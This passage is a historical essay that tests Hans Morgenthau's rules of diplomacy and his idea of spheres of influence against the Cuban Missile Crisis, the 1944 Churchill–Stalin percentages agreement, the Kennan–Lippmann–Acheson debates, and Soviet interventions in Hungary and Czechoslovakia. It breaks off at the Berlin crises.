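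In October Kennedy was more careful. The blockade let him increase the pressure in stages, and each stage gave Khrushchev time to stop. The secret promise let Kennedy make a concession without appearing to reward a threat, and Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had protected Cuba. Kennedy also prepared for the private offer to fail. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that they had drafted a statement in which the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, would publicly propose the missile exchange. Kennedy could then have accepted a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand.

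Castro was the weak ally who might have made a great power's decision for it. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within days, and he urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. He also ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. But according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an analysis that quotes assessments from the 1960s, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles, and even proposed UN inspection of the sites, without consulting the Cuban government.

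The rule probably saved many lives here, including Cuban ones. Castro still made the settlement harder to carry out. He refused to admit the inspectors, so the Americans had to count the missiles on the decks of departing ships, and Kennedy never formally promised not to invade, though neither he nor his successors invaded. Castro also resisted the removal of Soviet bombers until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them and Kennedy lifted the blockade.

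Kennedy treated Turkey in much the same way. He promised to remove missiles stationed there under a NATO agreement and did not tell the Turkish government about the bargain, though former advisers from his administration later wrote in Time that friends cannot be "led by silence."

### Soldiers and voters

The Joint Chiefs advised a surprise air strike from the start. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. On 27 October the chiefs recommended a large air strike within two days, followed by an invasion. Kennedy had earlier agreed that the air force would attack the site responsible if the Soviets shot down a plane, but when they did, he did not order the attack.

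Leaders could keep the final decision for themselves more easily than they could control everything their forces did. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kennedy feared that some trigger-happy colonel would start the war, and had missiles defused so that the order to fire could come only from the White House. He did not know that the Soviet officers who shot down the spy plane had acted without permission from Moscow. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

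The rule on public opinion gives the most mixed result. Kennedy spent the first six days of the crisis deliberating in secret, which protected him from demands for an immediate attack. He then used the television address to win support for a more limited measure than many in Congress wanted. But he never told Americans about the compromise over the Jupiters. Hiding it spared him political damage, but Americans could easily conclude that Khrushchev had simply given way to firmness and that compromise had been unnecessary. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* argues that interpretations of the crisis shaped decisions in Kennedy's administration and later ones.

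### What force and luck contributed

Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, gave the simplest rival explanation. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, he wrote that the crisis showed Moscow "backing down in haste when resolutely confronted". He was partly right. Khrushchev could not defend Cuba against an American invasion, and reports reaching him on 27 October suggested that one was close. Without that threat he would have had little reason to accept terms that looked like a defeat.

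But Brodie was writing while the promise about Turkey was still secret, so he was explaining a more one-sided retreat than had taken place. He also thought that the Soviets feared general war as much as the Americans did, which helps explain why Kennedy offered terms. The promise may have mattered less than the public exchange, because Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev argued for withdrawal on 28 October before his colleagues heard Dobrynin's report of the promise.

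The effect of the American lead in nuclear weapons is less clear. The political scientists Lebow and Stein describe the superpowers' attempts to use these weapons for political ends as largely futile. The Cuban crisis partly supports this view. The American lead was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles, and it did not give Kennedy the confidence to attack. But the fear of nuclear war strongly affected both men.

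Luck mattered most on 27 October. *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, concludes that the two countries came very close to nuclear war. Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and might have used them against an invading army on the beaches. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to surface. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

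No rule of diplomacy governs a submarine captain who has lost contact with Moscow. As War on the Rocks points out, the rules would greatly reduce unforced errors but would not prevent the misperceptions and miscalculations that often cause crises. The rules even added a danger in this case, because a blockade gives both sides time to think but also keeps their forces close together on high alert, which leaves more time for accidents. Kennedy accepted this risk because the alternative was to start the fighting himself, and what historians have since learned about the Soviet weapons in Cuba suggests that he was right.

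### What Morgenthau said about the crisis

Morgenthau did not treat the settlement as a model of his own rules. In a New Republic article on the blockade of 3 November 1962, summarized in Worldview, he argued that the case for action against a Soviet base in Cuba had existed before anyone found the missiles. He thought the Soviet presence at first threatened American predominance in Latin America, which he called "one of its vital interests", rather than America's physical safety. By emphasizing "offensive" weapons, he argued, Kennedy had implied that the United States would have no grounds to act once only "defensive" ones remained.

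Morgenthau was still dissatisfied five years later. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (1967), he noted that the United States had promised to leave Cuba alone, although Cuba was a Soviet outpost that directly affected American interests. But it had intervened on a huge scale in Vietnam, where the communist threat to those interests was remote at best. He used the contrast to show that "stop communism" was useless as a guide, because it led governments to do too much in one place and too little in another.

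Morgenthau was right about Vietnam, but Kennedy's judgement on Cuba has held up better than his. A communist Cuba without nuclear missiles threatened neither the territory nor the institutions of the United States, so by Morgenthau's own definition no vital interest was at stake. Castro's attempts to spread revolution in Latin America troubled several governments there but mostly failed. Kennedy left the survival of Castro's government out of the bargain, and Khrushchev could not easily have given way on that issue.

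The 1967 article also explains why the two leaders settled. Morgenthau wrote that both superpowers had recognized nuclear war against each other as a "suicidal absurdity" and had decided to avoid direct confrontation, competing through third parties instead. This agrees with his second rule, though it brought little peace to the countries where they competed.

### Are the rules too vague?

Morgenthau's disagreement with Kennedy supports the criticism that the rules are too vague to guide anyone. Both men could claim to be defending vital interests, yet they drew the line in different places. A critic can add that the rules can't be refuted, because an admirer can attribute any successful negotiation to following them and any failed one to breaking them.

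Morgenthau partly invited this complaint. In *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, the chapter that sets out his six principles, he claims that politics obeys objective laws and that a theory must be consistent with the facts and with itself. He also compares a rational theory of foreign policy to a painted portrait, which brings out the essence of its subject rather than showing everything, as a photograph would. He meant the theory to set a standard too, since he thought that rational policy was good policy. The rules of diplomacy belong to this practical side of his work. They are advice, so the right test is whether governments do better by following them.

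The rules are specific enough to reject, and LeMay rejected several of them in October 1962. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, had argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up his own ability to retreat, because the other side must then concede. This is nearly the opposite of Morgenthau's sixth rule. Kennedy tried something like Schelling's tactic, partly by accident, with his public warnings in September, but they did not stop Khrushchev, who had already sent the missiles. In October Kennedy kept his options open and got the missiles out. One crisis cannot settle which advice is better, but this one shows that the two approaches lead to different policies with different results.

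Munich is a harder case for the rules than Cuba. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had no crusading spirit in 1938. He tried to understand German grievances, gave up something not vital to Britain, and refused to let Czechoslovakia draw him into a war. He kept most of the nine rules, yet by Morgenthau's account his policy helped to make the Second World War inevitable. Morgenthau could reply that Chamberlain had less power behind him than the second rule requires. More importantly, Chamberlain had misjudged Hitler, whose unlimited aims no compromise could satisfy.

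That reply defends the rules by applying them only to rivals whose aims are limited. A government cannot use the rules to determine whether it faces such a rival. Morgenthau left that judgment to diplomats, who assess other nations' objectives, and he offered no formula for it. Lebow, in *Hans J. Morgenthau*, thinks that the later realist Kenneth Waltz and his followers removed the tensions and nuance from Morgenthau's approach in a misguided effort to make it more scientific.

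The word "vital" remains the weakest point. Morgenthau's strict definition is clear enough to use, and it would have kept the United States out of Vietnam, but his own treatment of Latin America in 1962 went well beyond it. A government that stretches the word as he did can refuse almost any compromise and still believe it is following the fourth rule.

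## How were spheres of influence meant to keep the peace?

Morgenthau's idea of a vital interest was hard to apply to Cuba or Vietnam, so he tried to define such interests geographically. A sphere of influence is a region in which rival powers accept, openly or tacitly, that one great power predominates. He thought that if the United States and the Soviet Union each decided which region it had to hold and stayed out of the other's, they could bargain over everything else.

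### Two lines and the space between

Morgenthau set out the four-step model under his third and fourth rules of diplomacy, in the later text that IR Folks from Times Past reproduces.

1. Each government defines the zone it must control to keep its territory and institutions safe.
2. Each withdraws from positions close to the other's zone or inside it. Morgenthau called these liabilities, because nobody could hold them in a war.
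3. Each draws a line, as far as possible from the other's, and makes it understood that to touch or even approach the line means war.
4. The two governments compromise over the countries in between.

Spheres of influence were meant to keep the peace largely by keeping rival armies far apart. Armies that face each other across a single border can start a war by accident, but if a wide belt of country separates them, each government has time to find out what the other is doing.

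Morgenthau thought bargaining over this belt was the hardest part of diplomacy. Each power has to allow the other some influence there without letting it take over the countries. Near its own line, each will want to keep the other's influence small, but must do so without absorbing its neighbours. He had no formula for this and expected governments to manage it by constant adjustment, with both firmness and self-restraint.

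West Berlin is a good test of the advice to withdraw. It lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and the Western garrison could not have held it in a war. By Morgenthau's reasoning, it was a liability. But about two million people lived there, and other West Germans would have judged every American promise by what happened to them. A government can't always treat an exposed position as a purely military matter, especially after publicly promising to stay.

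Morgenthau thought that the lines between spheres were easier to draw between two great powers than among several. Among five or six powers, a border that suits two may alarm a third, and an ally may become an enemy the next year. With two powers, there are only two sets of vital interests to compare. The American and Soviet homelands were also far apart, which made their vital interests more likely to be compatible.

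He nevertheless considered a two-power world the most dangerous kind when both blocs were crusading and in contact everywhere. Neither could easily let a country leave its bloc, and no third power could restore the balance by changing sides. Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in 1964, saying that two dominant powers would make fewer mistakes because they would watch each other closely and depend little on their allies. The two powers have not fought a war with each other since then, which supports Waltz, but nuclear weapons may have mattered more than the number of powers.

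### The percentages agreement of 1944

Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin tried something similar before the Second World War ended. LSE's *Record of the meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow* (1944) is the British minute of their talk on 9 October, with notes on where the Soviet minute differs. Churchill said Britain had to be the leading Mediterranean power and asked for "the first say about Greece", as Stalin had in Romania. Stalin agreed. Churchill advised against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans.

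According to the International Churchill Society, Churchill jotted percentages on a half-sheet of paper and pushed it across the table, and Stalin ticked it with a blue pencil. The British minute does not mention the paper and records only that Russia had a major interest in Romania, that Britain had one in Greece, and that the two were equally interested in Hungary and Yugoslavia. In the Soviet minute, Churchill introduces the paper as "rather dirty and rough". CVCE's *The division of Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin (1944)* gives the figures in Churchill's notes.

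| Country | Soviet influence | British influence |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 10% |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 25% |
| Hungary | 50% | 50% |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% |
| Greece | 10% | 90% |

The two foreign ministers, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov, haggled over the figures for the next two days, and Molotov got the Soviet share in Bulgaria and Hungary raised to 80 per cent. None of the four men said what a percentage of influence meant. The British in particular did not want to define it, according to *Churchill returns to Moscow*.

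British troops entered Athens within a week. In December, fighting broke out there between the communist-led resistance and a Greek government that depended on British support. Stalin gave the communists no help, and the International Churchill Society credits him with honouring the agreement. Churchill believed that it had saved Greece from communism. *Churchill returns to Moscow* also mentions evidence that Stalin had already decided not to intervene, in which case Churchill made concessions for something he would have had anyway. The agreement did not bring Greece lasting peace. Civil war resumed in 1946, with Yugoslavia as the rebels' main supporter, and the government won in 1949 with American money and weapons.

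Romania fared worse. According to Hi-story Lessons' *The Moscow Percentages Agreement*, the Red Army already occupied the country, and the Soviet Union then imposed a Stalinist system through local communists. In February 1945 a Soviet deputy foreign minister went to Bucharest and forced King Michael to dismiss his prime minister. Churchill told Roosevelt that he could hardly protest, since he had accepted Soviet predominance in Romania so that he could act freely in Greece. The king abdicated under pressure at the end of 1947.

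Churchill probably had not meant to concede this much. According to the notes to the LSE record, he urged Stalin not to impose regimes on the Balkan countries, and Stalin agreed. The armistice the Soviet Union had granted Romania a month earlier had also encouraged the Western allies to think Moscow would not make the country communist. Churchill apparently had in mind a Romania that followed Moscow in foreign policy and otherwise governed itself, but Stalin wanted control of its police and government. Morgenthau's model has the same gap, because it settles which power predominates in a country but not how that power may treat the people there.

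The Americans were not a party to the bargain. Roosevelt had asked that his ambassador, Averell Harriman, attend as an observer and that any decisions be preliminary. Four months later, at Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin signed a declaration promising free elections in liberated Europe, which conflicted with Stalin's private agreement with Britain. *Churchill returns to Moscow* suggests that the frank talk in October must have convinced Stalin that later British appeals to freedom and democracy were propaganda.

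The agreement held best where one side was clearly dominant and the other had few means of interfering. It had little effect where it called for equal shares. Hungary fell wholly under Soviet control, and Yugoslavia escaped it in 1948 because its communist leader, Tito, had his own army and broke with Stalin. This supports Morgenthau's view that the space between the two sides' lines is the difficult part.

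### Four proposals for a settlement

After 1945, American, British and French troops faced Soviet troops across the middle of Germany, with almost no space between them. The powers could accept that line as the boundary between two spheres of influence, or they could withdraw their armies and leave a buffer zone between them. Morgenthau favoured accepting the line, while Lippmann and Kennan wanted the armies to withdraw. Churchill mainly wanted talks to start.

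Lippmann made his case in a series of newspaper columns replying to Kennan, and collected them in 1947 as *The Cold War*. According to *Uncontained*, the navy secretary, James Forrestal, had circulated in Washington a telegram Kennan sent from Moscow, and then urged him to expand on it. Kennan published the result in the journal Foreign Affairs in 1947 under the name "X". He argued that the United States should meet Soviet pressure with "counterforce" wherever it appeared, and that after ten or fifteen years the Soviet system would break up or mellow.

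Lippmann agreed that only power would stop Soviet expansion, but he thought containment was the wrong way to use it. The policy depended on a prediction that Kennan himself said nobody could prove, and it left no margin for bad luck or mistakes. Moscow would choose where each contest took place. Congress would have to give the State Department unlimited authority or debate every case while the Russians moved in. The United States was strong at sea and in the air but lacked the infantry to hold positions deep inside Asia and Europe, a task Lippmann compared to trench warfare. He thought American power was better suited to forcing "a decision and a settlement".

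Lippmann also objected to the allies that containment required. The countries around the Soviet Union were weak and divided, and protecting them would use up the money and attention that Western Europe needed. The Western Europeans would try to escape a conflict that could turn their countries into a battlefield. He wanted the United States to concentrate on the Atlantic countries and to negotiate the withdrawal of the Soviet, American and British armies from the continent. He thought that the Red Army's presence in the middle of Europe mattered far more than communist ideology.

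Lippmann's forecast about the allies was wrong. Western European governments pressed for an American commitment and got one in NATO in 1949. Greece also held out, though he had used it as an example of a hopeless borderland. He was right about the Chinese Nationalists, who lost the mainland in 1949. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote of Congress, much as Lippmann had feared. Kennan's prediction about Soviet power came true after more than forty years instead of fifteen.

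Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, was more concerned with timing. In January 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he told the House of Commons that the best chance of avoiding war was to bring matters to a head with the Soviet government and reach a lasting settlement by formal and private diplomacy. In Edinburgh in February 1950, during a general election, he proposed another top-level meeting with the Soviet leaders, which he called a "parley at the summit". The Labour foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, dismissed the idea as a stunt. Churchill gave few details of the terms he would offer, so the proposal was more an argument for talking soon than a plan for Europe.

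By 1950 Morgenthau openly supported a negotiated settlement based on spheres of influence, according to *Hans Morgenthau and the National Interest*, an essay in Ethics & International Affairs. He developed the case in *In Defense of the National Interest* (1951). He thought the main danger was Russian imperialism, which used communism as an instrument and pursued aims the tsars would have recognised. Such a power might accept a boundary, unlike a movement committed to world revolution. The United States could not remove the Red Army from Eastern Europe without war, and its protests had not helped the people there. It would therefore lose little power by recognising Soviet predominance there, and it could ask in return that the Soviet Union respect the Western side of the line.

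Critics called this a sacrifice of small nations. Morgenthau could answer that the United States could not save them, but this does not fully justify recognition, because protests could still deny a country's rulers the legitimacy they wanted even if they could not free the country.

Kennan offered Eastern Europe more. In late 1957 he gave the BBC's annual radio talks, the Reith Lectures, and devoted the third to *The Problem of Eastern and Central Europe*. The Western governments wanted a united Germany that would be free to join NATO. Kennan argued that the Soviet Union would never withdraw from East Germany on those terms, but might if the American and British armies also left and Germany stayed out of both alliances. Others called this disengagement, the usual name for 1950s proposals to withdraw American, British and Soviet forces from the middle of Europe, but Kennan did not use the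 word in the lectures.

According to *Coexistence and Ideology*, a 1958 essay in Partisan Review, Kennan based his plan on the assumption that Europeans who were free to choose would choose democracy and the West. Even communists in Hungary and Poland would bring back free political institutions, though they would probably keep the factories in collective ownership. Local forces modelled on the Swiss army would defend the countries that the great powers had left. Denis Healey, a British Labour politician, reached a similar position for a different reason. King writes in *A Neutral Zone in Europe?* that Healey had once expected small nuclear weapons to make up for NATO's shortage of troops, and turned to disengagement after losing confidence in that defence.

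Kennan, who had made containment famous, was now asking for something close to what Lippmann had proposed in reply to him. Kennan always said that his "X" article had meant political resistance more than military encirclement, and in 1948 his planning staff had drafted a plan to pull the occupation armies in Germany back to a few garrisons. The government did not adopt it. *Rejected Architect and Master Builder* (2009), a study of Kennan and Dean Acheson, rejects the common view that the United States followed Kennan's plans in postwar Europe.

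### Acheson's answer

By contrast, Acheson, who was secretary of state from 1949 to 1953, wanted to delay serious negotiation until the West could negotiate from "situations of strength". He argued that the Soviet government made agreements only when it had no better choice. The West therefore first had to remove the weak points that invited Soviet pressure, by rebuilding Western Europe's economy and arming NATO.

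The policy of negotiating from strength suited 1950, when Western Europe had few troops and a negotiator would have had little to back up a refusal. Its weakness was that it set no date for talks. *Negotiation from Strength or a Meeting of the Minds*, a typescript now in the library of the University of California, San Diego, criticises the assumption that a strong United States could settle most disputed points in its own favour and would then no longer need its strength. If one government waits until it is stronger, its rival has the same reason to wait. Acheson left office without having begun talks on a general settlement.

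Acheson had also become more pessimistic. *Against Kennan*, a 1958 review in The Spectator, reports that he believed no agreement with Russia was possible, on nuclear weapons or anything else, and that he bought advertising space in German newspapers to denounce Kennan's views. In January 1958 he said in a statement that Kennan took a mystical view of power. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he expected a withdrawal to start a new wave of American isolationism and leave Western Europeans feeling abandoned.

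Acheson gave his full argument in "The Illusion of Disengagement", in Foreign Affairs that April. He argued that Soviet troops who left Germany would move a few hundred miles east and could come back in days. American troops would probably go home across the Atlantic, because the rest of Western Europe had little room for them, and Congress might never send them back. He also thought that a Germany without allies would sooner or later make its own bargain with Moscow, as it had in 1939.

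Kennan never fully answered the geographical point. Soviet tanks had gone back into Budapest in November 1956, only days after leaving. The comparison with 1939 was weaker, since the Germans of 1958 had no Hitler and most feared the Soviet Union. Acheson also did not explain how the division of Europe would ever end, or how the West could persuade the Soviet Union to leave Eastern Europe without offering something comparable.

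The timing also hurt Kennan. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957, seven weeks before his third lecture, and any rocket that could do this could soon carry a warhead to America. Kissinger (1958) wrote in *Raketengeschosse und westliche Allianz*, the German version of an article on missiles and the alliance, that the satellite had set off a serious debate within the West, which still had no agreed strategy for NATO. Europeans already wondered whether the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, so a proposal to withdraw American soldiers was bound to alarm them.

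### What each side gained by waiting

Churchill and Acheson disagreed about whose position time would improve, and the first evidence favored Churchill. On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. According to *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960*, American scientists had warned almost unanimously that the American atomic monopoly would not last long. If the monopoly had ever given the West an advantage in negotiation, the West had let that advantage lapse.

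The atomic monopoly may not have given the United States much bargaining power. During its four years, Stalin conceded nothing important on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 he blockaded Berlin. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and Stalin had good reason to doubt that Truman would use them in a dispute over Poland or Romania. A settlement in that period would probably have resembled the one Morgenthau proposed, with each side recognising what the other already held.

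Acheson's policy did make the West stronger. American military spending more than tripled during the Korean War, Western Europe's economy recovered, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in 1953 and a long-range missile in 1957. Neither side could expect to win a nuclear war or dictate terms to the other.

Waiting also meant that both sides would have to give up more in a settlement. West German membership was one of NATO's main sources of strength, and the West would have had to give it up for a Soviet withdrawal. Stalin had proposed a united and neutral Germany in 1952, before the West had so much to lose, though historians still dispute whether he meant it. In Eastern Europe, one-party rule had replaced the remaining coalition governments by 1949, and after the Hungarian revolt of 1956 Moscow had to assume that some of its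 allied governments would fall if its troops left. Acheson was right that the West could improve its position, but this did not make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with over Europe, as he had expected.

Churchill tried again after returning as prime minister in 1951. After Stalin's death in March 1953, Churchill called publicly for a conference of the leading powers, but President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were reluctant. The leaders met in Geneva in July 1955, three months after Churchill had retired and two months after West Germany had joined NATO, but they could not agree on Germany.

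### Telling limited aims from unlimited ones

Anyone who proposed talks with Stalin had to answer the charge of appeasement. Morgenthau accepted that appeasement could be disastrous. In *Politics Among Nations* he defined it as an attempt to meet an expansionist policy with methods suited to a rival content with the status quo. The mistake is to believe that the rival's aims are limited. If they were, compromise would end the dispute, but a rival with unlimited aims uses each concession to get into a better position for its next demand.

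His test was whether the rival wants to overturn the status quo or only to adjust it. Diplomats should seek a compromise over adjustments, such as a changed border or a share in controlling a waterway, and resist a rival that wants more. He thought treating a defensive rival as an aggressor was nearly as dangerous as compromising with a real one. A government that makes this mistake will arm and form alliances against the rival, which will feel threatened and arm in turn. Each will then take the other's response as proof of bad intentions. He saw much of this among the European powers before 1914.

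Morgenthau admitted that the test was hard to apply. Expansionist governments usually claim to want only justice or security. A government's aims can also change, and easy success may tempt it to ask for more than it first intended.

Hitler's demands in the 1930s illustrate the problem. He sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and obtained the Sudetenland that autumn. All three were German territory or had mostly German-speaking populations, so he could present each step as a correction of the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, which was neither, and the British government changed its policy within weeks. By then Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications and its army, so public events made his wider aims clear only after the concession had done its damage. Hitler had described his plans for conquest in the east years earlier in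 *Mein Kampf*, but governments seldom rely on a politician's early writings to predict what he will do in office.

Stalin's aims were harder to classify. He abandoned the Greek communists, as a ruler with limited aims might. But in the same conversation with Churchill he asked to reopen the 1936 convention on the Turkish Straits. According to LSE's record, he complained that it gave Japan the same rights as Russia, and said that if Britain had an interest in the Mediterranean, Russia had an equal one in the Black Sea. Churchill was sympathetic, and the request seemed to be for an adjustment. By 1946, however, Stalin had demanded bases in the Straits and part of eastern Turkey. He dropped the demands after the Turks refused and the United States supported them.

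Stalin may well have had no fixed list of aims. A ruler who takes what he can get easily and stops when it gets harder fits neither of Morgenthau's categories, because his aims depend partly on what his rivals do. Morgenthau and Acheson were each partly right about how to deal with such a ruler. He will respect a boundary if there is enough force behind it, and he has less reason to test it if his rival accepts his control of what lies on the other side.

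Since no test is reliable in advance, a government should also ask how much harm a concession would do if it has misjudged its rival. Giving up the Sudetenland was dangerous by this standard because it left Czechoslovakia unable to defend itself. Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was safe, since the United States would have been no less able to fight if Khrushchev had gone on to demand more. Recognizing the Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe was also safe for the West, though it wronged the people who lived there. Kennan's plan was riskier, because if he was wrong about Soviet intentions, the Red Army could have returned to Germany long before the Americans did.

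## Was Europe settled by accommodation?

Neither Kennan's plan for withdrawal nor Acheson's policy of waiting for strength produced a general settlement, but Europe became settled anyway. By 1975 every European government except Albania's had signed a document accepting the existing frontiers, and few people still expected a war over Germany. Diplomacy contributed less than Morgenthau had hoped. Armies drew the line in 1945, the superpowers got used to it through a series of crises, and negotiators put most of it in writing only after 1970.

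| Year | Step | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Austrian State Treaty | Negotiation among the four occupying powers and Austria |
| 1956 | Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising | Soviet force, with tacit Western acceptance |
| 1958–61 | Berlin crises and the Wall | Failed negotiation, then East German force with Soviet backing and tacit Western acceptance |
| 1963 | End of serious Soviet pressure on Berlin | Mostly tacit |
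| 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Soviet force, with tacit Western acceptance |
| 1970–72 | West Germany's treaties with the East | Negotiation |
| 1971 | Four Power Agreement on Berlin | Negotiation |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Negotiation among 35 states |

### The Austrian exception

In Austria the great powers did roughly what Kennan later proposed for Germany. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied the country since 1945, and the four governments had argued over a treaty for years. Early in 1955 the Soviet government stopped insisting that Austria wait for a German settlement. The Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, went to Moscow in April and promised that his country would be neutral on the Swiss model. The four powers and Austria signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May, the last foreign soldiers left that autumn, and the Austrian parliament then wrote neutrality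 into the constitution.

The Soviet Union gave up its foothold in eastern Austria, though Austria paid it in goods and oil for property the Soviets had seized there as German. The Western powers gave up any prospect of bringing Austria into NATO. The historian Trachtenberg (2025), in *Interviews with Roberto De Lapuente*, contrasts Austria's formally recognised neutrality with Finland's, which rested on a more informal understanding. Finland had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1948, but no Western power was a party to it.

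The bargain was possible because Austria was small, neither alliance badly needed it, and all four powers recognised its one elected government. Germany met none of these conditions. The Soviet Union also protected its position in neighbouring Hungary. Its troops were there under the 1947 peace treaty to guard supply lines to Austria, so withdrawing from Austria removed their legal basis. The day before the Vienna ceremony, the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Warsaw Pact, which provided a new legal basis for the troops to stay.

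### Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the unspoken rules

On 23 October 1956 a demonstration in Budapest turned into a national uprising. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, brought non-communists into his government, and on 1 November he declared Hungary neutral and withdrew it from the Warsaw Pact. He was asking for something like Austria's status. According to Byrne (2002), Soviet forces attacked at 4.15 a.m. on 4 November, and Nagy announced the invasion about an hour later in a 35-second broadcast.

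The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 people fled the country. More than 700 Soviet soldiers also died, according to a declassified Defense Department study published by the National Security Archive. The study cites an estimate that 26,000 Hungarians were imprisoned and as many as 600 executed, though other counts of the executions are lower. The new government hanged Nagy in 1958. According to Dissent's *Berlin and Geneva*, the UN General Assembly condemned the Soviet Union ten times, but the United States took no military or diplomatic action that might have led Soviet troops to withdraw.

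Alexander Dubček, who became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968, tried to avoid Nagy's fate. He ended censorship and promised reform, but kept repeating that his country would stay in the Warsaw Pact. On the night of 20 August Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded anyway. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks, which kept the deaths to about 140, far fewer than in Hungary. Dubček lost his post the following April, the party expelled some 300,000 members, and Soviet troops remained until 1991. President Johnson postponed nuclear missile talks he had been about to announce, but made no threat on Czechoslovakia's behalf.

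Soviet troops intervened against both Nagy, who had left the alliance, and Dubček, who had not. The Soviet leaders evidently wanted to control their neighbours' domestic politics as well as their foreign policy, as Stalin had in Romania.

Keal (1983), in *International Order and Spheres of Influence*, attributed each superpower's restraint to unspoken rules. No treaty obliged the United States to stay out of Hungary, but when one superpower used force in its own region and the other only protested, each learned what to expect the next time. After several such cases, both governments could plan on this expectation as a rule. It also protected the United States, whose invasion of the Dominican Republic in 1965 met only Soviet protests. Keal thought these rules contributed to international order, although the countries inside the spheres had no say in them.

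An agreed sphere of influence, like the one Churchill and Stalin bargained over in 1944, requires a government to endorse its rival's control of other countries. Both its critics and its rival can then hold it to the text. If the sphere is tacit, the government need only do nothing, and it can keep denying that any sphere exists. A tacit sphere suited American presidents, who had to consider the Yalta declaration and millions of voters of East European descent.

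The disadvantage of a tacit sphere is that it is vague, since each side has to infer the rule from the other's conduct. Etzioni (2015), in *Spheres of Influence*, treats spheres as tacit agreements that help to avoid war. *Norms in Great Power Competition* adds that peaceful change depends on whether states' expectations of a sphere are compatible. Those expectations were compatible enough over Hungary but less clear at the edges of the Soviet sphere. Ten days after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Johnson publicly warned against further aggression, with Romania in mind, although Romania was also in the Warsaw Pact.

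Zdeněk Mlynář, one of Dubček's colleagues, later recalled that Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, claimed to have asked Johnson whether the United States still accepted the results of Yalta and Potsdam. According to Brezhnev, Johnson assured him that it did. Historians have found no American record of this exchange. Brezhnev hardly needed the assurance, because the United States had not intervened when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

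### Did the spheres sacrifice small nations?

Hungary and Czechoslovakia are the strongest European evidence for the charge that spheres of influence make the great powers secure by sacrificing other people's freedom. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) defend the spheres, crediting Europe's stability in the Cold War to the separation of the American and Soviet spheres and to the understanding that each superpower would manage its own. They also point out that a liberal order grew up inside the American sphere, so a sphere need not harm its weaker states. This is true of Western Europe, but Hungary was in the Soviet sphere, and small countries seldom choose which sphere they are in.

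Realists answer, with Morgenthau, that only a war could have removed the Red Army, and add that a promise of help would have been empty. The American archives support the first point well. According to History News Network's *Eisenhower's Caution in Hungary in 1956 Broadly Justified*, Eisenhower rejected options such as tactical nuclear strikes on the supply routes into Hungary. Another Defense Department study, which History News Network also summarises, found that he had ruled out military intervention in Eastern Europe early in his presidency because he feared war with the Soviet Union. The official historian Ronald Landa, whose work the National Security Archive published, found that Eisenhower and Dulles hoped Soviet control would gradually erode.

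In the 1952 campaign, Eisenhower's Republicans promised to roll back communism. Averell Harriman, the former ambassador to Moscow, warned Dulles on television that the policy would put "the deaths of some brave people" on his conscience, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary's 50-year grudge*. Once in office, Eisenhower accepted the status quo in Eastern Europe but never changed the rhetoric to match. Some broadcasts by Radio Free Europe, which the American government secretly funded, encouraged Hungarians to expect outside help. The 1956 uprising had domestic causes and would probably have happened without the broadcasts, but the false hope they encouraged is good evidence for Morgenthau's view that Washington should have openly admitted what it could not change.

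The records give less support to the idea that the only choices were war and an empty promise. Notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings show that they agreed on 30 October to negotiate over withdrawing their troops but changed their minds the next day, before Nagy declared neutrality. Dulles had already said in public that the United States did not see the East European countries as potential military allies, and his ambassador repeated this in Moscow. The reassurance did not prevent the attack, but Washington never offered anything in return for a withdrawal, and Landa's study criticises Eisenhower for having "let the matter slide".

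An offer might well have failed. The Soviet leaders feared that other allies would follow Hungary, and the British and French attack on Egypt that week made them more reluctant to look weak. Still, Morgenthau's programme called for a serious attempt at a bargain, and nobody made one in 1956.

### The Berlin crises

In Berlin the unspoken rule could not work, because Western troops were inside the Soviet sphere. East Germans could escape to the West by taking a train across the city, and more than two and a half million left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree that West Berlin should become a "free city" without their garrisons, or he would give East Germany control of the access routes. He let the deadline pass, and the foreign ministers talked in Geneva through much of the summer of 1959 without result. Khrushchev renewed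 the demand when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961.

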